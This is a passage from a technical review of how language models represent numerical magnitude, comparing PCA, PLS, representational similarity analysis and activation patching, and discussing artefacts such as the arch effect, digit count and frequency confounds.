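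They then predicted the answers from the first *k* principal components or the first *k* PLS components, for increasing values of *k*. PLS reached a high R² within a few components and PCA did not. For birth year, seven PLS components gave an R² of 0.91. R² reached at least 0.79 for four of the other properties, but only 0.43 for elevation. The birth-year result was similar in Llama-2-7B (0.90 with eleven components) and Mistral-7B (0.89 with four), and lower in Falcon-7B (0.75 with four).

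These scores probably come from held-out entities. On the fitting data, the R² of PLS never falls as components are added, so it would not peak at four components in one model and eleven in another.

PCA ranks components by variance, and other differences between people account for more of the variance in the hidden states than birth year does. A researcher who looks at only the first two principal components would therefore miss birth year, even though the hidden states contain it. Heinzerling and Inui put the subspaces that Gurnee and Tegmark found with PCA at 50 to 100 dimensions, compared with 2 to 17 for PLS. The PCA figure is the number of top components a regression needs to capture most of the information.

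The researchers ran two controls to test whether PLS had produced its own result. In one, they shuffled the answers among the entities, and in the other, they replaced the hidden states with random vectors. Neither PCA nor PLS found a predictive subspace in either control. However, a complete shuffle doesn't rule out simple cues, such as the century or country that a person's name suggests, which could still explain part of the fit.

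When Heinzerling and Inui projected held-out entities onto two PLS components, the values visibly increased along some direction for every property except elevation, where the pattern was faint. This is evidence about the order of the values, but they did not measure the spacing between them.

They also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers, using activation patching, which means changing hidden states while the model runs. For each of 100 held-out entities, they added 80 different multiples of one PLS direction, one at a time, to the hidden states around the entity's name in five neighbouring layers. They then measured the Spearman correlation between the multiple and the number in the model's answer.

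The unedited model correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Editing along the first component moved the answer from 1815 at one extreme to 1941 at the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Editing along the fifth moved it more regularly, from 1880 to 2012, with a correlation of 0.98. The component with the largest covariance with the answers therefore does not always change them most smoothly.

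| Property | R² of PLS regression | Mean correlation under patching |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | at least 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | at least 0.79 | 0.55 |

Elevation had the worst fit of the six properties but one of the strongest effects, so a low R² doesn't mean that a direction is irrelevant to the model. R² depends on predicting elevation in raw metres, where a few very high places count heavily, while the patching score depends only on whether larger edits produce larger answers.

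The answers often changed in jumps. For the German town of Zittau, the first step towards larger populations moved the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and further steps moved it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may be more likely to output figures common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world. They conclude that the representation is apparently monotonic along this direction but not linear.

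Patching one property often changed the others. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for unrelated ones in Llama-2-7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in Llama-2-13B. Some spillover is reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. But its size suggests that part of each direction represents "larger" or "smaller" in general, especially in the smaller model. The main experiments patched only along PLS directions, so they don't establish that PCA directions would have had less effect.

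This work dates from 2024, and its models are now several generations old. The recall experiment by AlQuabeh and colleagues came a year later and did not use PCA. A more recent study compares target-aware and target-blind projections, but uses categories instead of numbers.

### Thirty personas

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models 30 personas that varied in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area. Each persona held four conversations on each of five topics, with 15 replies per conversation. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before each reply and tried to identify the persona from it.

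They trained a linear probe on the persona labels and took the ten main directions from its weights as a supervised subspace, which they compared with the subspace of the first ten principal components. In each subspace, they classified a hidden state by its ten nearest neighbours, using cosine similarity.

Their measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each persona, AUC is the probability that a random hidden state from that persona gets a higher score for that persona than a random hidden state from another. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the average AUC over all 30 personas, on conversations not used for fitting.

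| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Neighbours, all activations | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Neighbours, supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Neighbours, PCA subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Supervised minus PCA | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.172 |

The supervised subspace separated the personas much better than a PCA subspace with the same number of dimensions. At every size the researchers tried, up to 50 components, the PCA subspace did slightly worse than the full activations. Removing up to 25 leading components from the full space didn't help either, so the persona information was not merely hidden behind a few dominant directions.

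The supervised projection's advantage over PCA depends on having enough labelled examples. When Sun and colleagues analysed the first reply alone, they had about ten training examples per persona. With so few, the supervised subspace did no better than the full activations in Qwen or Mistral, and the gap between supervised and PCA fell to 0.025 in Qwen. Every persona and topic appeared in both halves of the data, so the study doesn't test whether the directions work on new topics.

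The advantage disappeared on a different task. The researchers compared results for the five emotions in the persona data with results for 1,000 single sentences with five levels of sentiment. For the emotions, the supervised subspace raised AUC by 0.095 to 0.154 compared with using all the activations. For the sentences, AUC changed by −0.024, +0.013 and −0.063 in the three models. The smaller sample doesn't fully explain the difference, because the subspace still improved AUC for the emotions when the researchers cut that data to about 1,000 hidden states.

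A likely reason is that the sentence task left little to recover. Neighbours in the full space were already within 0.03 to 0.09 of the linear probe on that task, so reducing the space to a few dimensions could easily lose as much as it gained. Sun and colleagues also caution that the two tasks differ in several ways, including whether they have a persona prompt and a conversation history.

Persona identification is a categorical task, and the supervised directions come from a logistic probe instead of PLS. The study is good evidence that the directions of greatest variance can miss information that a probe recovers easily. It doesn't show whether either kind of projection preserves the spacing of an ordered quantity.

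### Why an ordered sequence bends

PCA can also produce a curve that looks meaningful when the data contain only an ordered sequence. Suppose the hidden states for a series of numbers form a smooth path, and the PC1 scores rise steadily along it. The PC2 scores must be uncorrelated with the PC1 scores, so they can't also rise steadily, which would make the correlation positive, or fall steadily, which would make it negative. Unless the path is a straight line, which has no second component, the PC2 scores must therefore change direction at least once. The simplest such pattern on a smooth path is a single hump, which appears as an arch when the first two components are plotted.

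Statisticians call this the arch effect, or the horseshoe effect when the ends also curl inwards. The path does bend in activation space, so the curve is not a calculation error. But it is a mistake to treat the second axis as a separate variable, such as "distance from a typical number".

An exact case shows how this affects spacing. Let each step from one value to the next have the same length and go in a direction perpendicular to all earlier steps. A random walk in 4,096 dimensions is very nearly like this, because two random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With *n* values, the score of the *i*-th value on component *k* is proportional to

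$$\cos\!\left(\frac{k\pi\,(i-\tfrac12)}{n}\right)$$

and the variance of that component is proportional to 1/sin²(*k*π/2*n*). PC1 is half a wave, the second component is a full wave, and later ones oscillate faster. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the second component against the first is exactly a parabola. When *n* is large, the first two components hold about 61% and 15% of the variance. A PC1 share of 60% is therefore no evidence of a straight number line.

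Now let the five values be the powers of ten from 10 to 100,000. Every tenfold increase moves the hidden state equally far, and no activation is devoted to the raw value. The table shows the gaps along several projections, scaled so that the four gaps in each row average 1. The last column gives β as the geometric mean of the three ratios between successive gaps.

| Projection | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | β |
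|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PC1 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 1 |
| PLS, log target | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| PLS, raw target | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| Least squares, raw target | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 3.60 | 10 |

PC1 squeezes both ends of the sequence, although all the steps are equally long. The effect is stronger with more values, since the gap after the *i*-th of *n* values is proportional to sin(π*i*/*n*). If the numbers from 1 to 100 formed such a path, the gap between 90 and 91 would look less than a third as wide as the gap between 50 and 51. A researcher could mistake this for logarithmic compression, although PC1 would squeeze the small numbers just as much as the large ones.

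The table also shows that a bent path is enough to make PCA and PLS disagree. PC1 gives a β of 1, while PLS on the raw target gives 1.52, within the range of the PLS values in the number-line study. The extra dimensions that such a disagreement requires could be bends in a smooth path rather than a second scale for magnitude.

PC1 can even reverse part of the order. Suppose that distances between hidden states level off as the numbers get further apart, so that the squared distance reaches 63% of its maximum after one tenfold increase and 86% after two. If the numbers are sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100,000, PC1 reverses the order at both ends of the range, above about 24,000 and below about 42. The Spearman correlation is still about 0.94, so it would not reveal the reversals on its own.

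### Phantom oscillations

The same mathematics produces waves in many fields. Shinn named the problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) and showed that PCA can return oscillating components from data without oscillations if the data are smooth over time or space, or if they consist of copies of a signal with small shifts between them. Dyer and Kording discuss this work in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023). Population geneticists had already seen these waves in maps of human genetic variation. Estavoyer and François report in *Theoretical analysis of principal components in an umbrella model of intraspecific evolution* (2022) that critics of those maps argued such waves arise generally when genetic differences increase with geographic distance.

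In a simulation, Konstantin (2012) generated a single list of random levels, made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount and applied PCA. The components were sine and cosine waves, even though the original list was random. Because the shifts were random, the covariance between two positions depended only on the distance between them, and PCA on data with that property gives waves whatever the original signal. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems that look the same from every position.

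Small shifts have a simpler explanation. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all respond with the same curve *z*(*t*), but at slightly different times. If neuron *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and shift τᵢ, its response is approximately

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\;\approx\;a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t)$$

When neurons all follow the same curve *z*(*t*) at the same time, their responses lie along one dimension. Small shifts in timing between neurons add a second dimension that follows the slope of the curve, *z*′(*t*). The same argument applies to a language model if we replace neurons with activations and time with the size of a number. Suppose every activation rises along the same S-shaped curve, but each at a slightly different number. The slope of that curve is a hump, so PCA would show an arch even though all the activations respond to one quantity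 in the same way.

Such curves also appear when researchers follow hidden states through a model's layers. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, describes one component that developed with depth and another that peaked in the middle layers and returned to its starting level. The author later found that PCA of a random walk gives a similar picture.

### Comparing the curve with smooth random data

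Shuffling is a poor test for this problem. A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* proposed permuting the data to break their correlations and comparing the resulting variances with the real ones. But shuffling also destroys the smoothness, so any smooth data would pass the test, including a random walk. The comparison needs artificial data that are as smooth as the hidden states but have no other structure:

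1. Average the hidden states for each number and calculate the squared distance between every pair of numbers.
2. Average these squared distances over all pairs with the same separation, for instance all pairs that differ by a factor of two, and fit a smooth curve to the result.
3. Generate artificial activations as random curves whose squared differences follow the fitted curve on average.
4. Apply PCA to many such data sets and record the variance shares, the gaps and the turning points of each component.

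If the real arch falls within the range of the simulated ones, smoothness is enough to explain it. Step 2 has to average over pairs because PCA scores depend only on the distances between points, so artificial data that matched every distance would reproduce the real plot exactly. The number of artificial activations also matters because real activations are correlated with one another. If the simulations used 4,096 independent random curves, the results would vary too little between simulations and make an ordinary arch look exceptional.

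A quicker test is to change the range of numbers. An arch caused by smoothness turns near the middle of the sampled range, so the turning point should move when the range does. If the curve keeps turning at 100 whether the largest number is 1,000 or a million, something about the representation probably changes there.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) considered phantom oscillations in a network they had trained to predict the properties of atomic nuclei. The network's vectors for the number of neutrons formed a helix on the first three principal components. One of the researchers' two reasons for trusting the helix was that the network kept most of its accuracy when they removed all but the leading components. This shows that those components contain useful information, but it is weak evidence about the shape, because a smooth random path would also have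 most of its variance in the leading components.

Their other reason is more convincing. The components for the number of protons separated even numbers from odd ones, whereas smoothness would place neighbouring numbers close together. They also fitted a helix to the points. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, and changing its radius altered the curvature of the predictions. These experiments connect the shape to the network's output, which a plot alone cannot do.

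### Checks on a PCA plot

To check whether PCA has missed a quantity, a researcher should look at perhaps ten components and report each one's share of the variance and its Spearman correlation with the number. Choosing the component with the strongest correlation uses the target, so the result needs the same held-out test as PLS. With 26 numbers and ten components unrelated to magnitude, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.37 in absolute value by chance.

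The scatter plot matters as well as the variance shares. Dyer and Kording show three data sets with identical principal components: a single cloud, a mixture of clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA describes the single cloud well but misses the structure of the other two.

To test the effect of sampling, the researcher can repeat the analysis with the numbers spread evenly on the raw scale and again on the logarithmic scale. If the original sample covers the range well, the researcher can weight each hidden state by the inverse of its frequency instead of collecting new prompts. The researcher should compare the positions of a fixed set of numbers, such as the powers of ten, because changing the sample would change β or ρ even if the direction stayed the same. If the gaps between these numbers depend strongly on the sampling, PC1 doesn't support a claim about compression in the model.

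Averaging over prompts reduces the influence of everything else in the text. If each number appears in 20 randomly chosen templates, averaging cuts the variance contributed by the templates to about a twentieth. Using the same 20 templates for every number is better still, because a template that shifts all the hidden states equally then has no effect on the differences between numbers. Averaging usually raises PC1's share of the variance, so the researcher should report the share before and after. Averaging cannot remove features that always accompany a particular number, such as how many digits it has.

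## Measuring spacing without choosing a direction, and ruling out digit length

PCA and PLS both reduce the hidden states to a few directions, and the spacing of the numbers depends on the directions used. A researcher can avoid choosing directions by measuring the distances between hidden states in the full space and testing which number scale best predicts them. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis (RSA). Digit count still influences the result, because it affects distances as well as projections.

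### Comparing every pair of numbers

Cacioli applied RSA to numbers in five steps:

1. Put each number in several carrier sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and average its hidden states over the sentences.
2. Calculate the distance between every pair of averages. With *n* numbers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Calculate the distance that each scale predicts for the same pairs: |*a* − *b*| for a linear scale, |log *a* − log *b*| for a logarithmic one and |*aᵏ* − *bᵏ*| for a power law, with *k* fitted to the data.
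4. Rank the measured distances and the predicted distances, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks.
5. Shuffle the numbers among the averages many times, and count how often a shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

Ranking the scores on a projection discards their spacing, but ranking distances keeps most of it. For example, 900 and 1,000 are farther apart than 1 and 10 on a linear scale but much closer together on a logarithmic scale, so the two scales rank the pairs differently.

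Using ranks also makes the method robust to some kinds of bending. The previous section described a path whose steps are all perpendicular, and PC1 squeezed both ends of it. The distance between two points on that path grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. The square root doesn't change the order of the distances, so RSA would match the path perfectly with a logarithmic scale.

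The shuffling in the last step is a Mantel test. An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because it assumes the pairs are independent, and pairs that share a number are not. With 26 numbers there are 325 pairs, and moving one hidden state changes 25 of the distances. The Mantel test shuffles the number labels among the hidden states and leaves the distances between hidden states unchanged.

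A significant Mantel test shows only that the distances have some relation to the numbers. If the powers of ten from 10 to 100,000 lay on a perfectly logarithmic line, the distances predicted by a linear scale would still have a rank correlation of 0.71 with the measured distances. Choosing between scales requires comparing their correlations and resampling the numbers, not the pairs, to estimate how reliable the difference is.

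### Twenty-six numbers

Cacioli's numbers are 1 to 9, the multiples of ten up to 100, and 15, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Each appeared in five carrier sentences. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the preregistered tests covered the 16 layers in the second half of each. The study also included 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 distances, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

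The logarithmic prediction beat the linear one in all 96 combinations of model, quantity and layer, whether Cacioli measured distance by the angle between hidden states (cosine distance) or by the straight line between them (Euclidean distance). For numbers in Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 and an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 and 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear scale. The logarithmic prediction also did better at every layer tested in Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, but the fit was weaker, with an R² of at most 0.54 before the final layer.

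The fitted exponent *k* for numbers was about 0.01, which corresponds to a scaling rate index of 1.02 and practically logarithmic spacing. All the models had this same round value, so the fitting procedure may have stopped at a lower limit, and the best exponent could be even smaller.

The results from the 16 neighbouring layers are not independent, because each layer adds to the output of the one before. The durations and distances are weaker evidence than the numbers because Cacioli wrote them in mixed units. Equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than different quantities in the same unit. Larger units generally go with larger quantities, so the unit words could produce much of the logarithmic pattern.

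Cacioli then trained a ridge probe to predict the logarithm from the same 26 averages. As expected with so few examples, R² was 1.0 at every layer, so it could not be used to pick a layer. To check the probe's direction, Cacioli required the PC1 scores of the averages to correlate with log magnitude at more than 0.80, and they did.

This check supports the PCA result of AlQuabeh and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the probe and PC1 point the same way. Suppose the PC1 scores correlate with the logarithm at 0.9, and the rest of the logarithm lies in patterns with a hundredth of PC1's variance. The probe needs large weights on those patterns to fit the rest, so the shortest weight vector that fits perfectly is about 78° away from PC1.

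The probe's direction did affect the model's output in some layers. Cacioli added multiples of that direction to the hidden states while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and repeated this with ten random directions.

| Model | Layer | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 | 4.07 times |
| Llama | 23 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral | 13 | 2.85 times |
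| Mistral | 22 | 2.29 times |

At Llama's layer 5, the average shift in the probability of an answer was 2.8 percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it was 0.1 points in the results table but 1.1 in the text. The 1.1 figure agrees with the ratio of 1.22. Cacioli concludes that early layers use the magnitude direction and later ones don't, but the contrast is large only in Llama. These runs were also exploratory. The preregistered version used digits, which both models compared almost perfectly, so there was little room for an effect.

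The linear probes of Zhu and colleagues predicted logarithms, so they did not conflict with the PCA findings, though Cacioli argues that the distances reconcile the two. The distances do not show whether the hidden states contain a direction with linear spacing. A direction with 1% of the variance contributes 1% of the total squared distance, so a probe could read evenly spaced numbers from it even if RSA strongly favoured a logarithmic scale. Cacioli accepts that the finding concerns the distances and does not show that the model stores a logarithm as a single quantity.

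Cacioli, the study's only author, used 26 numbers and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance and reported the ones that failed, which makes the main result more credible. A larger and less regular set of numbers could still change the interpretation.

### Distances in the full space

The distance between two hidden states includes every difference between them, even those unrelated to magnitude. If each number had its own unrelated component of the same size, all the squared distances would grow by the same amount and their ranks would stay the same. A feature that only some numbers share is a bigger problem because it can change the ranks.

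*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reports that different model families represent numbers with nearly the same set of sinusoidal waves, and that assessments of how well models encode order must account for this. A wave with a period of ten gives 3, 13 and 23 the same value. In Cacioli's set, 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in zero, so such a wave would give those 16 the same value while spreading out the numbers from 1 to 9, which would look like compression.

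Mistral's digit-by-digit tokenizer could have a similar effect, because Cacioli recorded the hidden state at the last token. For those 16 numbers the last token is always "0", whereas each single-digit number ends in a different token.

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two hidden states, measured from the origin, so adding the same vector to every hidden state changes it. Such a shift doesn't affect Euclidean distance or PCA. For hidden states of length 1, cosine distance is half the *squared* Euclidean distance, so if cosine distances were exactly proportional to differences in the logarithm, Euclidean distances would be proportional to the square roots of those differences, as on the path of perpendicular steps. The same scale can therefore fit best under both metrics even when the metrics imply different shapes.

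Straight-line distance also differs from length along a curve. Over a quarter of a circle, the straight-line distance between the ends is 90% of the length of the arc. Over half a circle it is 64%, and over a full circle it is zero. If the numbers lie on a path that curls back towards itself, two numbers that are far apart in value can be closer together in the representation than two neighbouring numbers.

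Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a path of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break, although the text never states this number. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest a straight number line.

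Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages traced a path resembling a helix on the first three. The cosine similarity between the averages for two counts fell as the counts got farther apart, became negative, and then rose again. They call this rebound ringing.

They attribute it to fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions. In a toy model, they arranged points in a ring so that each was similar only to its neighbours, which is easy in 150 dimensions. When they kept only the five leading dimensions, the same ripples appeared. Since PCA can create ripples from any smooth path, as the previous section explained, the plot alone would be weak evidence. But the researchers also replaced the model's count with another inside the six-dimensional subspace,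 and this was enough to change its line breaks.

For this path, RSA would show an imperfect match with any scale on which distance keeps growing, even though the counts are in perfect order. The linear probe would produce a nearly even number line, and although both results would be accurate, neither would describe the path.

Adding up the distances between neighbouring values gives the length along a path, but the sum is more sensitive to noise. If each average has noise with total variance *v*, each squared distance grows by about 2*v*, so the distances between finely spaced values can be mostly noise. A more reliable test compares moderately close pairs, for instance 20% apart, at different points in the range. If the spacing were logarithmic and the path had constant curvature, all these pairs would be equally far apart.

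### Digit count as an alternative explanation

Each tenfold increase adds a digit, so digit count rises in steps with the logarithm. The two correlate at 0.93 for Cacioli's 26 numbers. A PC1 that reflected only digit count would therefore have passed the check that required a correlation of 0.80. A PC1 that reflected the raw value would have narrowly failed, at 0.76.

RSA has the same weakness. The table shows how well each scale would predict the distances between the 26 numbers under three simple arrangements, with Llama's results for comparison.

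| Arrangement | R², logarithmic prediction | R², linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic line | 1 | 0.35 |
| Linear line | 0.35 | 1 |
| Evenly spaced by digit count alone | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, best layers | 0.83–0.88 | 0.14–0.32 |

A model that represented only digit count would clearly appear to favour the logarithm. But if the distance between two numbers were any function of their digit counts alone, the R² for the logarithmic prediction could not exceed 0.67. Llama's R² is above this limit, so its distances contain information beyond digit count. In most of Qwen's layers, R² was no higher than 0.54, so we can't conclude the same there.

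Cacioli tested this objection by predicting the distances from log magnitude and digit count together. The partial R², which measures what one predictor adds to the other, was 55% to 63% for log magnitude and 8% to 15% for digit count. But the analysis had no term for the leading digit, and 24 of the 26 numbers have only one non-zero digit. A model that represented the leading digit and the number of zeros separately, with no single quantity for size, would put 2 and 3 as far apart as 20 and 30 or 200 and 300, just as a logarithmic scale does.

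*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, also by Cacioli, measures the effect of an extra digit directly. It covers six models and two ranges of consecutive or nearly consecutive numbers, 4 to 20 and 70 to 130. It compares a prediction based only on logarithmic distance with one that also adds a fixed amount whenever two numbers have different digit counts. The second fitted better at every layer in the preregistered range of every model.

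The gain in rank correlation was small around 10, between 0.02 and 0.09, and larger around 100, between 0.16 and 0.48. To check whether an arbitrary dividing line would work as well, Cacioli repeated the analysis on the numbers from 11 to 19, split at 15, and from 130 to 170, split at 150. The extra term made the fit worse at 15 and improved it by at most 0.04 at 150.

The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers from 4 to 20. Logarithmic spacing would make it only about 1.05 times as long. If every extra digit moved the hidden states by the same amount in the same direction, groups around successive powers of ten would be evenly spaced and the scaling rate index β would be 1. The letter strings in the number-line study roughly followed this pattern.

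### Digits and edit distance

Models also represent the individual digits. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000. Each probe predicted a position on a circle,

$$\left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right]$$

where *t* is the digit, so 9 lies next to 0. On held-out numbers, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In bases other than 5 and 10, accuracy never exceeded 16%. When a single circle had to represent the whole number, fewer than 1% of the predictions were right.

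The models' mistakes also showed a digit-by-digit pattern. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. A model that compared sizes alone should make the fewest mistakes when the hundreds differ.

To test whether the model uses the circles, the researchers moved one digit halfway around its circle while Llama answered questions of the form "375 + 0 =". The answer changed to exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. An earlier method, which moved hidden states along a linear number direction, produced exactly the intended number less than 1% of the time.

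Levy and Geva acknowledge that these results don't exclude a separate direction for magnitude. Identifying 1,000 exactly requires an error below 0.05%. The logarithmic probes of Yuchi and colleagues recover magnitude well, but their median error was about 2.3%, so they would usually fail this test.

But digit circles do affect distances. If the hidden states consisted only of these circles, 200 would be more than three times as far from 250 as from 300, because 0 and 5 lie on opposite sides of a circle while 2 and 3 are neighbours. The numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would all be equally far apart. Digit circles alone would therefore not produce logarithmic spacing, but combined with digit count they could produce something close to it on a set of round numbers.

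Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found a similar mixture in models' judgements. They asked six models to rate how similar two numbers are, for every pair from 0 to 999, and tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The other was based on the logarithm:

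$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|} = 1-\frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}$$

Zero needs a small correction, which the formula omits.

| Question format | R², logarithm-based distance | R², edit distance | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Marked as integers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Marked as strings | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Replacing the logarithm-based distance with a linear one lowered the combined R² for plain numbers from 0.73 to 0.57. The models therefore treated numbers partly as compressed quantities and partly as text, and a hint about the format changed the relative contribution of each but eliminated neither. Edit distance depends partly on digit count, since turning 7 into 700 takes two insertions. Every number in this range is a single token in the models tested, so differences in token count can't explain the pattern.

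The researchers also trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the question to predict the logarithm-based distance between the two numbers. Its predictions correlated at 0.92 with that distance but also at 0.39 with edit distance. Because this hidden state comes after both numbers, the probe reflects how the model compares them rather than where it places each one.

### Frequency

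Frequency also follows magnitude, because small numbers are more common in text. To relate it to β, Awad and colleagues fitted a power law to the integer counts in each training corpus:

$$\text{count}(N) \propto N^{\alpha}$$

where α is negative. β tended to be higher in models trained on flatter distributions, which have an α closer to zero.

Frequency could influence the spacing during training, as efficient coding theory predicts. The hidden states could also contain frequency itself. Under the power law, log count is a constant plus α log *N*, so a direction that reflects log frequency would have logarithmic spacing, with β equal to 1 for any α. If the direction reflected raw frequency instead, β would be 10^α, or about 0.17 for the exponent of −0.77 that Cacioli measured in web text.

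This second value rises as the distribution flattens, which is the pattern Awad and colleagues found. So their result could mean either that models exposed to more large numbers space them more widely, or that PC1 partly measures how common a number is. Zhou, Fu and colleagues claim in *FoNE* that the vectors models assign to number tokens mainly reflect frequency, although a direction in the later layers may behave differently.

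Cacioli tried to rule out frequency by choosing 26 nouns with nearly the same range of probabilities as the numbers. The distances between nouns followed their meanings (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) and were almost unrelated to frequency (0.04 to 0.17). This is good evidence against a strong frequency direction shared by all words, but there could still be one specific to numbers.

Cacioli (2026) later analyzed the same hidden states in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measuring how much each number's hidden state varied between the five carrier sentences. This variation correlated with the number's frequency (Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.85), possibly because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. The analysis cannot separate frequency from magnitude, because the small numbers in the set are generally the common ones.

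The variation could also bias the distances, since averaging over five sentences leaves about a fifth of the variance between sentences. If small numbers vary more, this makes them look farther apart. After Cacioli removed the shift that each sentence caused in all the numbers, the remaining variation fell by only about 3% to 6% from 1 to 1,000, so the bias is probably small here.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text. A researcher can therefore separate frequency from magnitude by comparing 500 with 497 and 503, which have almost the same magnitude but are far less common. If 500 lies well away from the line between the other two, roundness or frequency affects the hidden states, and a set made up of round numbers will give misleading results.

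### Varying magnitude at a fixed digit count

The most direct way to rule out digit count is to use numbers of one length. The three-digit numbers span nearly a factor of ten, and Llama 3 gives each of them a single token. But linear and logarithmic predictions are harder to tell apart over this range, so the measurements have to be more precise. For numbers spread evenly from 100 to 999, the linear prediction accounts for 81% of the variance in the logarithmic one, compared with 35% for Cacioli's set.

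Precision is easy to gain because there are 900 three-digit numbers. A suitable design groups them by leading digit and averages the hidden states within each group:

1. Record the hidden states for all the numbers from 100 to 999 in the same carrier sentences.
2. Average over the 100 numbers with each leading digit, giving nine averages.
3. Measure the eight distances between neighbouring averages, from the 100s to the 200s and so on up to the 900s.
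4. Measure the distances between averages that are farther apart, such as the 100s and the 600s or the 100s and the 900s.

Each group contains every possible pair of final digits once, so the effects of those digits largely cancel. Every step in the third measurement changes the leading digit by one, so edit distance, digit circles and a linear scale all predict eight equal steps. On a logarithmic scale, the step from the 200s to the 300s is about three times as long as the step from the 800s to the 900s. If the measured steps shrink like this, neither digit count nor digit circles can explain it.

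Both a linear scale and digit circles would predict equal steps, but the fourth measurement distinguishes the two. The 900s are farther from the 100s than the 600s are on a straight number line, but closer on a digit circle, where 1 and 9 are two places apart and 1 and 6 are on opposite sides.

PCA and PLS can use the same nine averages. Digit count is the likely source of the disagreement if, with groups centred on powers of ten, β is higher under PLS on the raw value than under PCA, but the two methods give similar gaps within the three-digit numbers. The powers-of-ten analysis and the fixed-length analysis should use the same layer.

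Frequency still falls from the 100s to the 900s, so the design doesn't remove it as a confound. A researcher can exclude round numbers and dates, then include each group's average log frequency as a second predictor of the distances. For sets that mix digit counts, the researcher can apply the same control to the Mantel test as to a probe, shuffling numbers only among others of the same length.

Changing the notation is not a reliable way to rule out digit length. Leading zeros make 007 and 700 equally long, but the number of leading zeros then indicates the magnitude. Scientific notation keeps the length fixed over many orders of magnitude, but it writes out the whole-number part of the logarithm as the exponent. Number words avoid digits, but Levy and Geva report that their digit probes also work on number words to some extent, so the model may convert the words into digits internally.

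Digit length cannot explain structure in how a model represents a quantity that never appears as a numeral, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count increases. This resembles the loss of resolution for larger numbers that a compressed scale predicts.

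## Testing whether the model uses the direction

Projections and distances describe how a model arranges its hidden states, but the model may not use that arrangement to produce its answers. PC1's share of the variance and the R² of a PLS fit would both stay the same even if the later layers did not use the direction. An intervention tests this by shifting hidden states along the direction while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

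### A good fit with no effect

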